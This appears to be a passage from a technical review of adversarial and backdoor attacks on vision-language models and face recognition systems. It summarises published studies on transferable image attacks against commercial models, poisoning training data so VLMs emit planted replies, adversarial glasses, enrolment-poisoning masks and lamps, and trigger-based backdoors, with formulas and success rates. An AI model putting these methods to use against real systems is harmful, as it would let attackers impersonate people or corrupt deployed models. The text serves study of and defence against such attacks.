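Attempts to force exact replies from a model that wasn't used to make the image have mostly failed. Bailey and colleagues computed one image using two open models, LLaVA-13B and InstructBLIP. It worked 99.8% of the time on LLaVA-13B and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but never on a third model, BLIP-2. Aichberger and colleagues made a single patch that worked at least 90% of the time on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision but failed on a fourth version that they had left out of the search.

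*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) covers more than 40 models and has a slightly different goal, finding images that make a model comply with harmful requests. Broad transfer was again very hard to achieve. Some images carried over between models that started from identical weights, but not when the models learned to combine pictures and text through different training procedures. This suggests that the exact reply depends on how the language model takes in the encoder's features, which varies between models.

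Making a model misdescribe a picture is much easier. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, left the reply out of the search altogether. They altered a picture x until its features resembled those of a different picture in five open models at once:

minimise over δ: Σₘ Dₘ( fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x_target) )

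Each fₘ is one open model's image encoder, Dₘ measures the distance between two sets of features, and no pixel value may change by more than 16/255. If a commercial model has learned similar features, it should also describe the target picture.

In August 2026 Jia and colleagues tried 1,000 such pictures on each of five commercial models, asking for a description of at most 25 words. The attack success rate was 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna, 59.6% on GPT-5.6 Terra, 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports similar rates for a related method, 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

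Jia and colleagues defined success loosely. They had another model, GPT-4o, compare the description with one of the target picture, and counted a similarity of 0.5 out of 1 as a success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes results for a threshold of 0.9, at which its attack succeeded in only 3.8% of cases on GPT-5.4, 12.1% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. The attack and models differ from those in Jia and colleagues' study, so the threshold doesn't explain the whole gap. Even a threshold of 0.9 is much less strict than requiring a word-for-word match.

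The August tests used one question, and each altered picture imitated one chosen target. They did not measure whether an image could make these commercial models write a sentence of the attacker's choice, or make an agent built on them obey a command. An agent that misjudges what a picture shows might still choose the wrong product. Han and colleagues report that their attack transferred to models left out of their search. It may transfer more easily because the agent only has to prefer one listed item to the others.

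The feature search is closer to the face-unlock example than forcing a fixed sentence is, because in principle it could also move the embedding of an attacker's face towards that of a phone's owner. The attacker would need a picture of the owner, though, and the result would imitate only that person.

### Planting the reply through training data

An attacker who can't read a model's weights may still be able to slip examples into its training data. Each poisoned example has a picture with the trigger, an ordinary question and the attacker's reply. Training uses the same token-by-token loss as the pixel search.

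*BackdoorVLM* used two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and about 20,000 clean examples. One of the planted replies was a fixed refusal to answer. The table shows how often the trigger produced this refusal on test pictures with varied questions, at a poisoning rate of about 1%.

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Faint wave pattern | 0.0% | 14.0% |
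| Faint overlay on the whole picture | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| One particular picture in place of the original | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| Special text in the question | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Neither model gave the refusal when the trigger was absent, and both answered ordinary questions almost as well as before. The small patch, the trigger most like the noise square in the face-unlock example, hardly worked at all until the training set contained more poisoned data, probably because a change across the whole picture gives the model more to learn from than a small patch does. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the patch succeeded 99.3% of the time with the same parts of the model in training.

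Text was a stronger trigger than any image. When the poisoned examples contained both a patch and special text, the text alone later produced the refusal in 99.8% to 100% of cases, and the patch alone never did. The models had learned only the text, which was the easier signal, so an attacker who wants a purely visual trigger has to keep such text out of the poisoned examples.

An attacker who controls a model's training can teach it to respond to a small trigger in an image. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes TrojVLM, in which a pattern of about 20 by 20 pixels makes the model insert chosen text into a caption or answer that otherwise still fits the picture. TrojVLM adds terms to the training loss to keep the rest of the reply sensible. According to *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025), most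 earlier attacks require the attacker to change the training objective in this way or have access to the model's internals, which limits their use against a model that someone else trains.

Poisoning alone avoids that requirement, but the attacker still has to get enough examples into the data. In the *BackdoorVLM* experiments, 1% of the training data was roughly 200 examples. The same share of a commercial developer's training data would be far more, and results from two open models with a small training set can't show whether 200 would still be enough.

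## Worn patterns and poisoned enrolment: attacks that leave the face recognition model untouched

Poisoned training data changes the model itself. An attacker can also leave a face recognition model unchanged and alter either the face in front of the camera or the stored record it is compared with.

### Glasses made for one wearer and one target

In 2016, a year before the toaster sticker, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterned eyeglass frames that made a network mistake the wearer for somebody else. (Glasses can also serve as the trigger of a backdoor, but nobody had tampered with these networks.)

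The attack used something as visible as glasses because a faint pattern would be lost on paper. In a digital file, where the search could alter any pixel of the face, impersonation succeeded every time with an average change of only 1.7 brightness levels per pixel. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9, more than thirteen times as much. Glasses frames can carry much stronger colours without looking out of place, and they cover only about 6.5% of the face picture.

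The networks were closed-set classifiers, so the search could raise the score of the target's class directly. It minimised a sum of three terms:

minimise over r: Σₓ ℓ( f(x + r), t ) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

Here r is the colouring of the frames, x ranges over photographs of the wearer, t is the person to impersonate, and ℓ is the negative log of the probability that the network f assigns to t. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight the other terms. Using a set of photographs, about 30 in one timed run, makes the frames work across small changes of pose and expression. At each step, the program also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, a limited precursor to expectation over transformation.

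TV is total variation, which keeps the pattern smooth:

TV(r) = Σ √( (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

A pixel that differs by 3 from the one below it and by 4 from the one beside it adds 5 to the total. Cameras reproduce abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels badly, and smooth frames look more like something a person might wear.

A pixel's non-printability score (NPS) is the product of the distances between its colour and each of 30 colours that the printer can produce. The score is zero if the pixel matches any of the 30, and high if its colour is far from all of them. The printer also shifted the colours it could produce, so the researchers measured the shift and corrected for it before printing.

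Three of the researchers wore the glasses, which cost about $0.22 a pair to print. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. The table shows how often each network identified the wearer as the target, and how often its confidence also passed a threshold. Sharif and colleagues set the threshold at 0.85 for the network trained to recognise ten people and 0.90 for the one trained to recognise 143, which kept accidental false acceptances at or near zero.

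| Wearer | Target | People the network knew | Named as target | Named above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Milla Jovovich | 10 | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| B | Wearer C | 10 | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| C | Clive Owen | 10 | 16.13% | 0.00% |
| A | John Malkovich | 143 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| B | Colin Powell | 143 | 16.22% | 0.00% |
| C | Carson Daly | 143 | 100.00% | 100.00% |

The results depend heavily on who is impersonating whom, and six pairs are too few to tell how often an attacker would meet a difficult one. Wearer C had trouble with the smaller network even when he was only trying to avoid recognition, and needed frames covering 10% of the picture. Sharif and colleagues suspect that this was because he was the only person wearing glasses in its training pictures, so the network associated glasses with him. If so, the same association may have helped wearer B, who was trying to impersonate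 him. The wearers had no frames on in the comparison photographs, so we can't tell from these what effect ordinary glasses would have had.

Avoiding recognition was easier than impersonation, with success between 80% and 100%, a difference that also appeared in the coloured-light tests on stop signs.

The main attack needs the network's weights. In a smaller digital test, Sharif and colleagues attacked Face++, a commercial service they had trained on the same ten people, using only the names and confidence scores it returned. All four attempted impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the attacker and target, but they didn't print those glasses.

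The frames still work when photographed, at least in a room with steady light, but they are made for one wearer and one target. The search that produced the pattern did not account for anyone else's face wearing it. To attack an open-set system, the search would have to optimize for the target's embedding instead of a class score. Sharif and colleagues note that a liveness check can stop many attacks with photographs and masks. Glasses leave most of a live face in view, but Sharif and colleagues did not test their frames against such a check.

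### Changing the record instead of chasing it

The glasses have to move the wearer's embedding all the way to the stored record, because this attacker can't alter the record. An attacker who can influence enrolment can move the record too.

An attacker can do this by enrolling a blended picture of several people, known as a face morph, in the hope that each of them will match it. The same geometry that makes a master key hard to build limits the number of people who can match. At a threshold of 0.35, one record could match at most eight people whose embeddings are at right angles to one another. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* describes a related attack called UniID, which disguises the enrolled face using photographs of the intended attackers. Its success dropped almost to zero with ten attackers.

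The same study introduces the Facial Identity Backdoor Attack (FIBA), which avoids this limit by having everyone wear the same pattern. An insider, meaning anyone entitled to enrol a face, enrols while wearing a printed mask over part of the face. Other people who later wear copies of the mask match the insider's record. Despite the attack's name, the model contains no backdoor.

The change from an ordinary adversarial patch is small on paper. Let v be the insider's picture, x the picture of some other person, and x ⊕ p the picture of that person wearing pattern p. The two searches maximise these averages over many people x:

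ordinary patch: cos( f(x ⊕ p), f(v) )

FIBA: cos( f(x ⊕ p), f(v ⊕ p) )

FIBA's mask only has to make its wearers resemble one another, which is much easier than making everyone resemble the insider, as an ordinary patch must. Suppose, as a simplification, that an embedding is the sum of a part from the person and a part from the mask. The insider contributes (1, 0, 0), a stranger (0, 1, 0), and the mask (0, 0, 2).

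| Face shown at verification | Embedding | Cosine with the insider's bare-faced record, (1, 0, 0) | Cosine with the insider's masked record, (1, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider, no mask | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Stranger, no mask | (0, 1, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stranger, masked | (0, 1, 2) | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The mask doesn't help against a normal record, because the mask doesn't look like the insider. Against the poisoned record, it supplies most of what the two embeddings have in common. A mask that also hides half of each person's own contribution would raise the last figure to 0.94. Real networks don't add up the parts of a face this neatly, but the study measured both effects. When the researchers covered the same region in 1,000 pairs of pictures of different people, the pairs became more similar. Covering the eyes and nose had a larger effect than covering the mouth or cheeks. The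 optimised masks also worked best over the eyes.

The search needs no photographs of the people who will use the mask. It normally used 50 pictures of unrelated people, but one was enough for a success rate above 90% on most of the models tested. Other terms in the loss keep the pattern smooth, soften its edges and limit how different two masked faces look to a separate vision network. The last term stands in for liveness checks that the researchers couldn't inspect.

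### How well the mask worked

The first tests were digital, with the mask pasted into both pictures. The researchers computed the mask on one face recognition model and tested it on that model and five others, at a threshold of 0.35, which is stricter than the models' usual settings. On a collection of pictures showing people at different ages, masked strangers matched the insider in every case on the first model and in 96% to 99% of cases on the other five. With an ordinary patch computed by almost the same program, the match rate was 82% on the first model and between 0.2% and 14% on the others. Bare faces matched less than 1% of the time.

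The ordinary patch did better on some other collections, reaching 85% on one of the models it wasn't computed for. FIBA did worse when the researchers computed the mask from lower-quality pictures, with one combination falling to 52%. The reported success rates include no comparison with a plain mask of the same shape, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from the computed pattern and how much from covering everyone's eyes.

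The researchers then tested five commercial face-matching services. Five volunteers acted as insiders, and five others wore printed copies of each insider's mask, which gives 25 pairs.

| Service | Mask pasted into both pictures | Pasted at enrolment, worn at verification | Worn both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 100.00% | 96% | 96% |
| Face++ | 100.00% | 92% | 96% |
| Alibaba | 99.60% | 60% | 56% |
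| Tencent | 42.66% | 24% | 32% |
| Huawei | 18.55% | 16% | 8% |

One pair accounts for four percentage points in the last two columns, so small differences between those columns mean little. Wearing a printed mask at enrolment as well did not clearly weaken the attack, although a second picture then had to go through a printer and a camera. The researchers suggest that the distortions partly cancel. This fits the embedding account, in which the mask has to look the same both times but doesn't have to look right. They don't know why two services resisted the attack better, but suggest that these may use more robust models or some method of detecting the mask.

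Finally, they tested three access-control devices with built-in liveness checks, allowing each wearer up to three attempts to adjust the mask's position. The attack succeeded for all 25 pairs on one device and for five on another. For the third, the study reports both 13 of 25 and 42%, although 13 of 25 is 52%. All three devices were also described as able to recognise people in surgical masks. When the attackers wore a surgical mask along with the printed pattern, the attack succeeded for every pair on every device, presumably because the pattern was then almost the only distinctive feature in view.

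*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* also reports success above 95% in different lighting and above 85% at angles of up to 20 degrees to either side. These tests covered one service and used edited photographs, so they are weak evidence of how a real mask behaves in bad light.

FIBA resembles the face-unlock example in that the attackers don't need access to the target's model and anyone can wear the pattern. But it is an all-to-one attack, so it opens only the record of an insider who enrolled with the pattern. The need for an insider is probably less of an obstacle than it sounds, because user surveys used in the study suggest that few people enrol under supervision, and some systems let users upload their own picture.

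A guard who watches people enrol would notice a printed mask. The researchers recommend checking the quality of enrolment pictures, looking for patches, and asking people to take off surgical masks at verification. They also tried retraining a model to tell faces apart when they carry the same computed pattern. The masked faces became less similar at first, but with further training the model got worse at recognising ordinary faces, and then the masked faces became more similar again.

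### A lamp that poisons the enrolment of someone else

FIBA's insider has to cooperate. *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) removes that condition by using light as the pattern. The victim unknowingly enrols in a room where the attacker controls a lamp. Later the attacker stands under the same kind of light and tries to pass as the victim.

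The attack relies on most phone cameras reading an image one line at a time. A lamp that flickers fast enough looks steady to a person, but the camera records the flicker as bands of light and dark. If the sensor reads 75,000 lines a second and the lamp flickers 500 times a second, the pattern repeats every 150 lines. Lamps of different colours, flickering out of step, produce coloured stripes. Like FIBA's mask, these stripes add the same component to both embeddings.

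Li and colleagues tuned the light using only the accept-or-reject decisions of one open face recognition model. They then added simulated stripes to pairs of photographs and tested them on that model and two commercial services, with up to three attempts per pair. Coloured stripes succeeded in 82% of cases on the open model and in 88% and 85% on the services, compared with 34%, 17% and 65% for plain stripes. After enrolling under the coloured stripes, victims could still verify under normal light in 84% to 92% of comparisons, so many would have no reason to enrol again.

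With a real lamp, success fell to between 10% and 40%, depending on the phone and the light pattern. Five people took part, forming ten pairs, so the attack worked on between one and four pairs. In one set-up it worked on 20% of pairs with the lamp a metre from the phone and on none at a metre and a half. The attacker can't control where the stripes fall across the face, and the phone's automatic exposure may change their width and strength between enrolment and verification. The stripes are much harder to line up than a FIBA mask, which the wearer can push back into place.

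(Li and colleagues also studied a system that retrains its classifier on the enrolment pictures. There the stripes become the trigger of a true backdoor, because the new training changes the model. Coloured stripes succeeded in 86% to 89% of simulated cases.)

The lamp attack comes closer than FIBA to opening a stranger's account, because the victim doesn't have to be an accomplice. In the simulations, one light setting worked on many victims, so an attacker who controls the lamp in a room where a whole company enrols might later be able to pass as many of its staff. Li and colleagues didn't test that case directly. The attacker still has to set up the lamp before the victim enrols, and a phone whose owner enrolled at home has no stripes in its record to exploit.

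Rejecting every striped picture would also turn away honest users, because ordinary fluorescent lamps can leave stripes. Li and colleagues tried a filter to remove the stripes. On the open model, it cut the success rate of coloured stripes from 82% to 53% and lowered the rate at which the model accepted the victims themselves from 92% to 89%.

### Moving a record after enrolment

Faces age, grow beards and appear in different light, so after enrolment some systems may add each newly accepted picture to the user's template, the stored set of embeddings that represents that user. *Biometric Backdoors*, by Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, describes an attacker who exploits this by getting a series of carefully chosen pictures accepted until the template includes the attacker's own face. The victim enrols normally and does not cooperate with the attacker.

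The attacker has a copy of the face recognition network, one photograph of the victim and repeated access to the camera. The attack uses coloured glasses like those of Sharif and colleagues, with a new pair for each step. The first pair moves the attacker's embedding just far enough towards the victim's for the system to accept it. The system adds that embedding to the template, which extends the accepted region slightly in the attacker's direction, so the next pair can alter the attacker's appearance a little less. The attacker repeats this until they can get in without glasses.

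How fast this works depends on how the system compares a face with the template. Suppose the embeddings lie on a line, with ten enrolled pictures of the victim at 0 and the attacker's bare face at 1.5, and the system accepts anything within a distance of 1. If the system measures the distance to the average of the stored embeddings, adding a sample at 1 moves the average to 1/11, or about 0.09, and the acceptance limit to 1.09. Each later sample, placed at the new limit, shifts the average by less because the template is growing, and the attacker needs seven samples in total to bring the limit past 1.5. If the system instead measures the distance to the nearest stored embedding, one sample at 1 extends the limit to 2, and the attacker's bare face matches.

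Lovisotto and colleagues tested 1,000 attacker-victim pairs on three networks, with ten enrolled pictures per victim. They counted an attack as successful once the system accepted more than half of the pictures of the attacker without glasses.

| Network | Comparison with | After 1 injection | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | average | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| FaceNet | nearest sample | 40% | 93% | 95% |
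| VGG16 | average | 4% | 19% | 85% |
| VGG16 | nearest sample | 61% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | average | 2% | 20% | 97% |
| ResNet-50 | nearest sample | 38% | 95% | 96% |

The measured results agree with the example. Giving recent pictures more weight helps the system keep up with a changing face but also helps the attacker. With an average weighted this way, between 55% and 86% of attacks succeeded after three injections.

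The attacker doesn't know exactly which samples the system will accept and must avoid repeated rejections, since a phone may ask for a passcode after a few. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore used other people's data to estimate how far each pair of glasses could go without being rejected, and the system accepted at least 79% of the samples chosen this way. It rejected the victim about as often as before, because the old embeddings stayed in the template. In earlier work by other researchers, new samples replaced old ones, so the system soon began to lock the victim out, which would probably lead the victim to enrol again.

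The attack was much weaker without a copy of the right network. When glasses computed on one network were used against another, the attack succeeded in 5% to 30% of pairs after ten injections, and it usually failed because the system never accepted a first sample. In all of these tests, the glasses were added digitally to existing photographs rather than worn as printed pairs. This attack probably needs more precision than ordinary impersonation, since each sample has to fall within a narrow range between the two faces.

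The victim here can be a stranger, as in the face-unlock example, but the pattern is only a tool for getting the attacker's face into one person's template. After the attack, the system accepts the attacker's own face, so nobody else can use this way in. The first step also requires glasses that already make the attacker pass as the victim. An attacker who can make such glasses has access from the start, and the poisoning only lets the attacker keep it without wearing them.

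As a countermeasure, Lovisotto and colleagues propose watching the direction in which the template moves. For each new embedding xᵢ, the system calculates its offset from the centre c of the template, Δᵢ = c − xᵢ, and then compares consecutive offsets:

cos θ = (Δᵢ · Δᵢ₊₁) / (‖Δᵢ‖ × ‖Δᵢ₊₁‖)

Poisoned samples all lie towards the attacker's face, so their offsets point in nearly the same direction and the cosine is high. Genuine pictures usually scatter more. If the cosine is too high, the system removes the suspect samples.

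Genuine changes can also have a consistent direction, as when a user grows a beard, so the researchers tested the method on more than 1.1 million genuine updates, grouped by age, pose, facial hair and glasses. With the threshold set so that false alarms and missed poisonings were equally common, both rates were between 5% and 8% overall for single comparisons, and between 11% and 15% for users in glasses or sunglasses. The method caught more than 99% of attacks at the second injection. At that point, a system that compares faces with the average was still accepting fewer than 6% of the attacker's bare-faced pictures.

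Detecting the attack at the second injection may be too late for a system that uses the nearest stored sample, where one injection was enough in 38% to 61% of cases. The test sequences also contained only poisoned samples. On a phone in daily use, the owner's own pictures would often come between them, and a check that compares only neighbouring updates could miss the direction the poisoned samples share. Asking for a PIN or password before each update, as Lovisotto and colleagues report that Windows Hello does, would stop an attacker who doesn't know it, but it would add a step for the owner.

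## Poisoned photographs: teaching a model to obey a trigger

An attacker who can add pictures to a model's training data doesn't need to tamper with anyone's stored record later. Two 2017 studies showed how well this data poisoning can work, one on digits and traffic signs and one on faces.

### Stamping and relabelling

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a trained one. The customer chooses the architecture, so the attacker can't add a second network to detect the trigger and must produce the same effect through the weights alone. The customer also tests the network on pictures the attacker has never seen and rejects it if it makes too many mistakes.

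To make a poisoned example, the attacker stamps a pattern k onto an ordinary picture x and replaces the true label y with the target label t:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ( α · k + (1 − α) · x )

y′ = t

The first line is the same pixel-by-pixel blend that Le Roux and colleagues use, with a mask m that is 1 where the pattern covers the picture and 0 everywhere else. A lower α makes the pattern fainter.

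Gu and colleagues began with a network that reads handwritten digits. Their smallest trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where genuine pictures are always dark. They tried all 90 ways of making the network read one digit as another. The network gave the attacker's digit for at least 99.91% of test pictures with the bright pixel, and its error rate on clean pictures rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In another version, the trigger made the network read every digit as the next one up, so a trigger can switch on a rule as well as a fixed answer. The attack still worked when poisoned pictures made up only 10% of the training set.

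They then poisoned a traffic-sign detector, using as the trigger a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Depending on the trigger, the detector labelled between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs carrying it as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% without poisoning and between 87.1% and 90.2% with it. However, the version trained on the bomb recognised only 76.3% of genuine speed-limit signs, down from 88.3%, so a customer who checked each class separately might have noticed a problem. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector identified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though this result comes from a single photograph.

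### Why accuracy on clean pictures survives

Training on the poisoned collection minimises the sum of two losses over the weights θ:

minimise over θ: Σ ℓ( f(x; θ), y ) over clean pictures + Σ ℓ( f(x′; θ), t ) over poisoned pictures

The attacker doesn't have to add the second sum, because the training program treats the poisoned pictures like any others.

The two sums conflict only if they require different outputs for inputs that the network can't tell apart. Suppose the network should label a photograph of Ben as "Ben", but label the same photograph as "Maria" when the trigger is added. One of its features, h, is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and the last layer adds w × h to Maria's score. A clean photograph of Ben scores 9 for Ben and 2 for Maria, and h = 0 doesn't change either score. With the trigger present and w = 12, Maria's score rises to 14 and her probability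 to more than 99%.

The gradient of the loss with respect to w is proportional to h, which is zero for every clean picture. Training on clean pictures therefore never lowers w, while each poisoned picture of somebody else raises it. Testing on clean pictures can't reveal the backdoor either, because h is zero for those too.

Gu and colleagues found something close to this in their traffic-sign network. Three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger had no visible effect on the others. In the digit networks, some filters in the first layer had specialised in detecting the trigger.

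These neurons can still affect a network after it is retrained for a new task. Gu and colleagues took a poisoned network for American signs, kept its convolutional layers and retrained the rest on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. When the researchers first multiplied the input weights of the trigger neurons by 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs. But the test measured only whether the trigger caused errors, and the new network no longer had the American labels that the attacker had linked to the trigger.

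### One photograph, a sheet of noise and a pair of glasses

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, who doesn't know the network or the genuine training data and can only add a few pictures, as a dishonest member of a data-collection team might. They trained a network called DeepID from scratch on about 600,000 video frames showing 1,283 people, and counted an attack as successful only if the target's probability exceeded 85%.

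The attack that needs the fewest poisoned images uses one photograph of one face as the key. Chen and colleagues made five copies of the photograph, changed each pixel at random by up to five brightness levels, and labelled the copies as a different person. They tested the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies. The attack succeeded on every test image in all ten repetitions, and accuracy on clean pictures stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning.

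Only five pictures in 600,000 were poisoned, but the test pictures were nearly identical to those five. The result therefore shows that the network can memorise a photograph, not that it would accept a new photograph of the same attacker. The ratio can also understate how much the poisoned pictures influence training. The training program drew 90 pictures of every person in each pass through the data, so if the target had only 100 genuine pictures, about four of the five poisoned ones would appear in every pass.

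A pattern that works on many faces needs more pictures. One pattern Chen and colleagues tried was random noise blended over the whole photograph. The table shows how often DeepID returned the target's name after they poisoned it at α = 0.2 and tested it with the noise at three strengths.

| Poisoned pictures | Noise at α = 0.1 | Noise at α = 0.2 | Noise at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% |
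| 230 | 5.06% | 74.70% | 99.92% |
| 577 | 6.80% | 75.02% | 99.97% |
| 1,154 | 14.17% | 93.15% | 100% |

The attacker can therefore keep the pattern faint in the training data, where a person might inspect it, and strengthen it when using it. Chen and colleagues also gave the poisoned networks the noise pattern with no face behind it, and the networks always named the target.

In that test, the network classified an image of random noise as a person. This doesn't fully reproduce the face-unlock example, because the researchers fed the noise directly into the network. In a complete system, the face detector would probably find no face in it. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that blending noise over a whole photograph isn't practical in front of a camera, so they turned to glasses.

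Chen and colleagues stamped the glasses onto the training faces at α = 0.2, so the frames were barely visible, and tested them at α = 1, as if someone were wearing them. With 57 poisoned pictures, medium-sized purple sunglasses succeeded more than 90% of the time, which is the source of the often-quoted figure of about 50 pictures. That figure doesn't apply to all glasses, since large black reading frames succeeded only 7.25% of the time with the same number of pictures. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes. With 577 pictures, every pair they tried succeeded more than 90% of the time. Other glasses never triggered the backdoor, so the network wasn't responding to just any glasses.

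For the physical test, five people wore real reading glasses and real sunglasses, and the researchers photographed each person from five angles. They tested one person at a time and poisoned the training data with the other four people's 20 photographs and digitally stamped faces, so the network had never seen the person being tested. With the sunglasses, two of the five wearers passed as the target in every photograph after 40 poisoned pictures, while the other three still failed in some photographs after 200. With the reading glasses, 80 poisoned pictures guaranteed each wearer success in only one photograph out of five. Strangers could therefore use the glasses, but much less reliably than the digital results suggest.

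Starting from a network trained on clean faces didn't reliably help the defender. Chen and colleagues took VGG-Face, a larger network, kept its first 37 layers unchanged and retrained only the last one on poisoned data. The purple sunglasses now needed 230 poisoned pictures to succeed more than 90% of the time, even when stamped at full strength, but 11 were enough for the noise pattern to succeed 99.86% of the time.

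### Poisoned pictures with correct labels

Anyone who looks through the training data may notice that pictures of many different people are labeled "Maria". *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, calls this mislabeling a dirty-label attack. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned pictures show the target, so their labels are correct.

Simply stamping the trigger onto Maria's own pictures doesn't work well. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that when the attacker stamped only pictures from the target class, the success rate rose above 50% for just one class, even at 25% poisoning. The network can already recognise these pictures from their content, so training on them does little to teach it the trigger. In the example with Ben and Maria, the loss on a picture of Maria is close to zero before w has grown at all, so its gradient barely changes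 w.

The remedy is to make the pictures harder to recognise before stamping them. *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* (2022) gives the formula:

x_hard = arg max over z of ℓ( g(z), y ), with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε

Here g is a separate network that the attacker owns, z is a candidate picture, and ε keeps the change too small for a person to question the label. This is the search for an adversarial example, but the attacker uses the result as training data. Because the change weakens the usual cues, a network trained on these pictures has to rely more on the trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a different method, in which the trigger never appears in the training data. The attacker slightly alters pictures of the target until their features resemble those of other pictures that carry the trigger.

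Attacks that keep the correct labels on poisoned images, called clean-label attacks, generally need a higher poisoning rate than attacks that change the labels, and still succeed less often, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). Faces seem to be especially difficult. In *MakeupAttack*, Sun, Jing and colleagues (2024) tried two clean-label attacks on networks that recognised 62 people, and the average success rates were 11% and 25%. With 270 people, the averages were 49% and 68%, although both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on one of the three networks.

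Sun and colleagues blame the data, since pictures of one person vary so much in pose, light and background that a network may overlook a subtle trigger. The number of pictures available to poison may also matter, because a clean-label attacker can alter only the target's own, which are 1.6% of the data when 62 people have equal shares. They give a poisoning rate of 10% for every attack they tested, but a strict clean-label attack could not reach that rate on this data.

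### Triggers computed from the model's own neurons

An attacker may have a trained model but none of its training data. Briefly retraining the model on a few faces stamped with a trigger often fails, because the new pictures change the weights too little to override its recognition of the original person. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018) describes an attack that avoids this problem by using a trigger the model already responds to.

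The attacker first picks the trigger's shape and position, and a few neurons inside the network. A gradient search then fills in the colours:

minimise over k: Σⱼ ( vⱼ − aⱼ(k) )²

Here aⱼ(k) is the activity of the chosen neuron j when pattern k is the input, and vⱼ is the much higher activity that the attacker wants it to reach. This is the same kind of search used to make an adversarial patch, but it targets neurons inside the network instead of the final answer.

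The attacker then creates data for retraining. For each person the model can recognise, a second search adjusts the pixels of a starting picture until the model confidently recognises that person in it. These pictures may not look much like the people, but they replace the missing data. The attacker retrains part of the network on two copies of each picture, one without the trigger, labelled as the original person, and one with the trigger, labelled as the target. The first copy preserves normal behaviour, and the second strengthens the path from the chosen neurons to the target.

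On a face recognition network with 2,622 possible answers, the trigger produced the target in 95.5% of cases, and accuracy on ordinary faces fell by 2.6 percentage points. The attacker has less freedom than with a usual backdoor, because the search determines what the pattern looks like. The attacker also needs access to the weights, which a poisoner doesn't need.

### Everyday objects, and why earrings fail

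Most early triggers were digital patterns pasted into image files. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven cheap objects that served as triggers. They then retrained the last layers of three face recognition networks to tell the ten people apart. In the results below, a quarter of the training pictures showed someone wearing the trigger and were labeled as the target.

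| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

The earrings did worst on two of the three networks and damaged all three. DenseNet's 85% is less impressive because its accuracy on clean pictures had fallen to 63%.

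Wenger and colleagues moved the objects by digital editing and found that position made the difference. Size didn't explain it, since the tattoos were about as small as the earrings. With the earrings placed on the face, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on VGG16 and clean accuracy returned to 100%. When they moved the sunglasses off the face, success fell from 99% to 81%. Maps showed that the areas with the most influence on the networks were mostly in the middle of the face, so the networks had trouble learning anything at its edge.

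This training set had only about 430 clean pictures, so a poisoning rate of 25% of the total means roughly 140 poisoned ones. That number is within the range that Chen and colleagues needed, although their poisoning rates were far lower. The percentage alone is therefore a poor guide to how much work an attacker would have to do.

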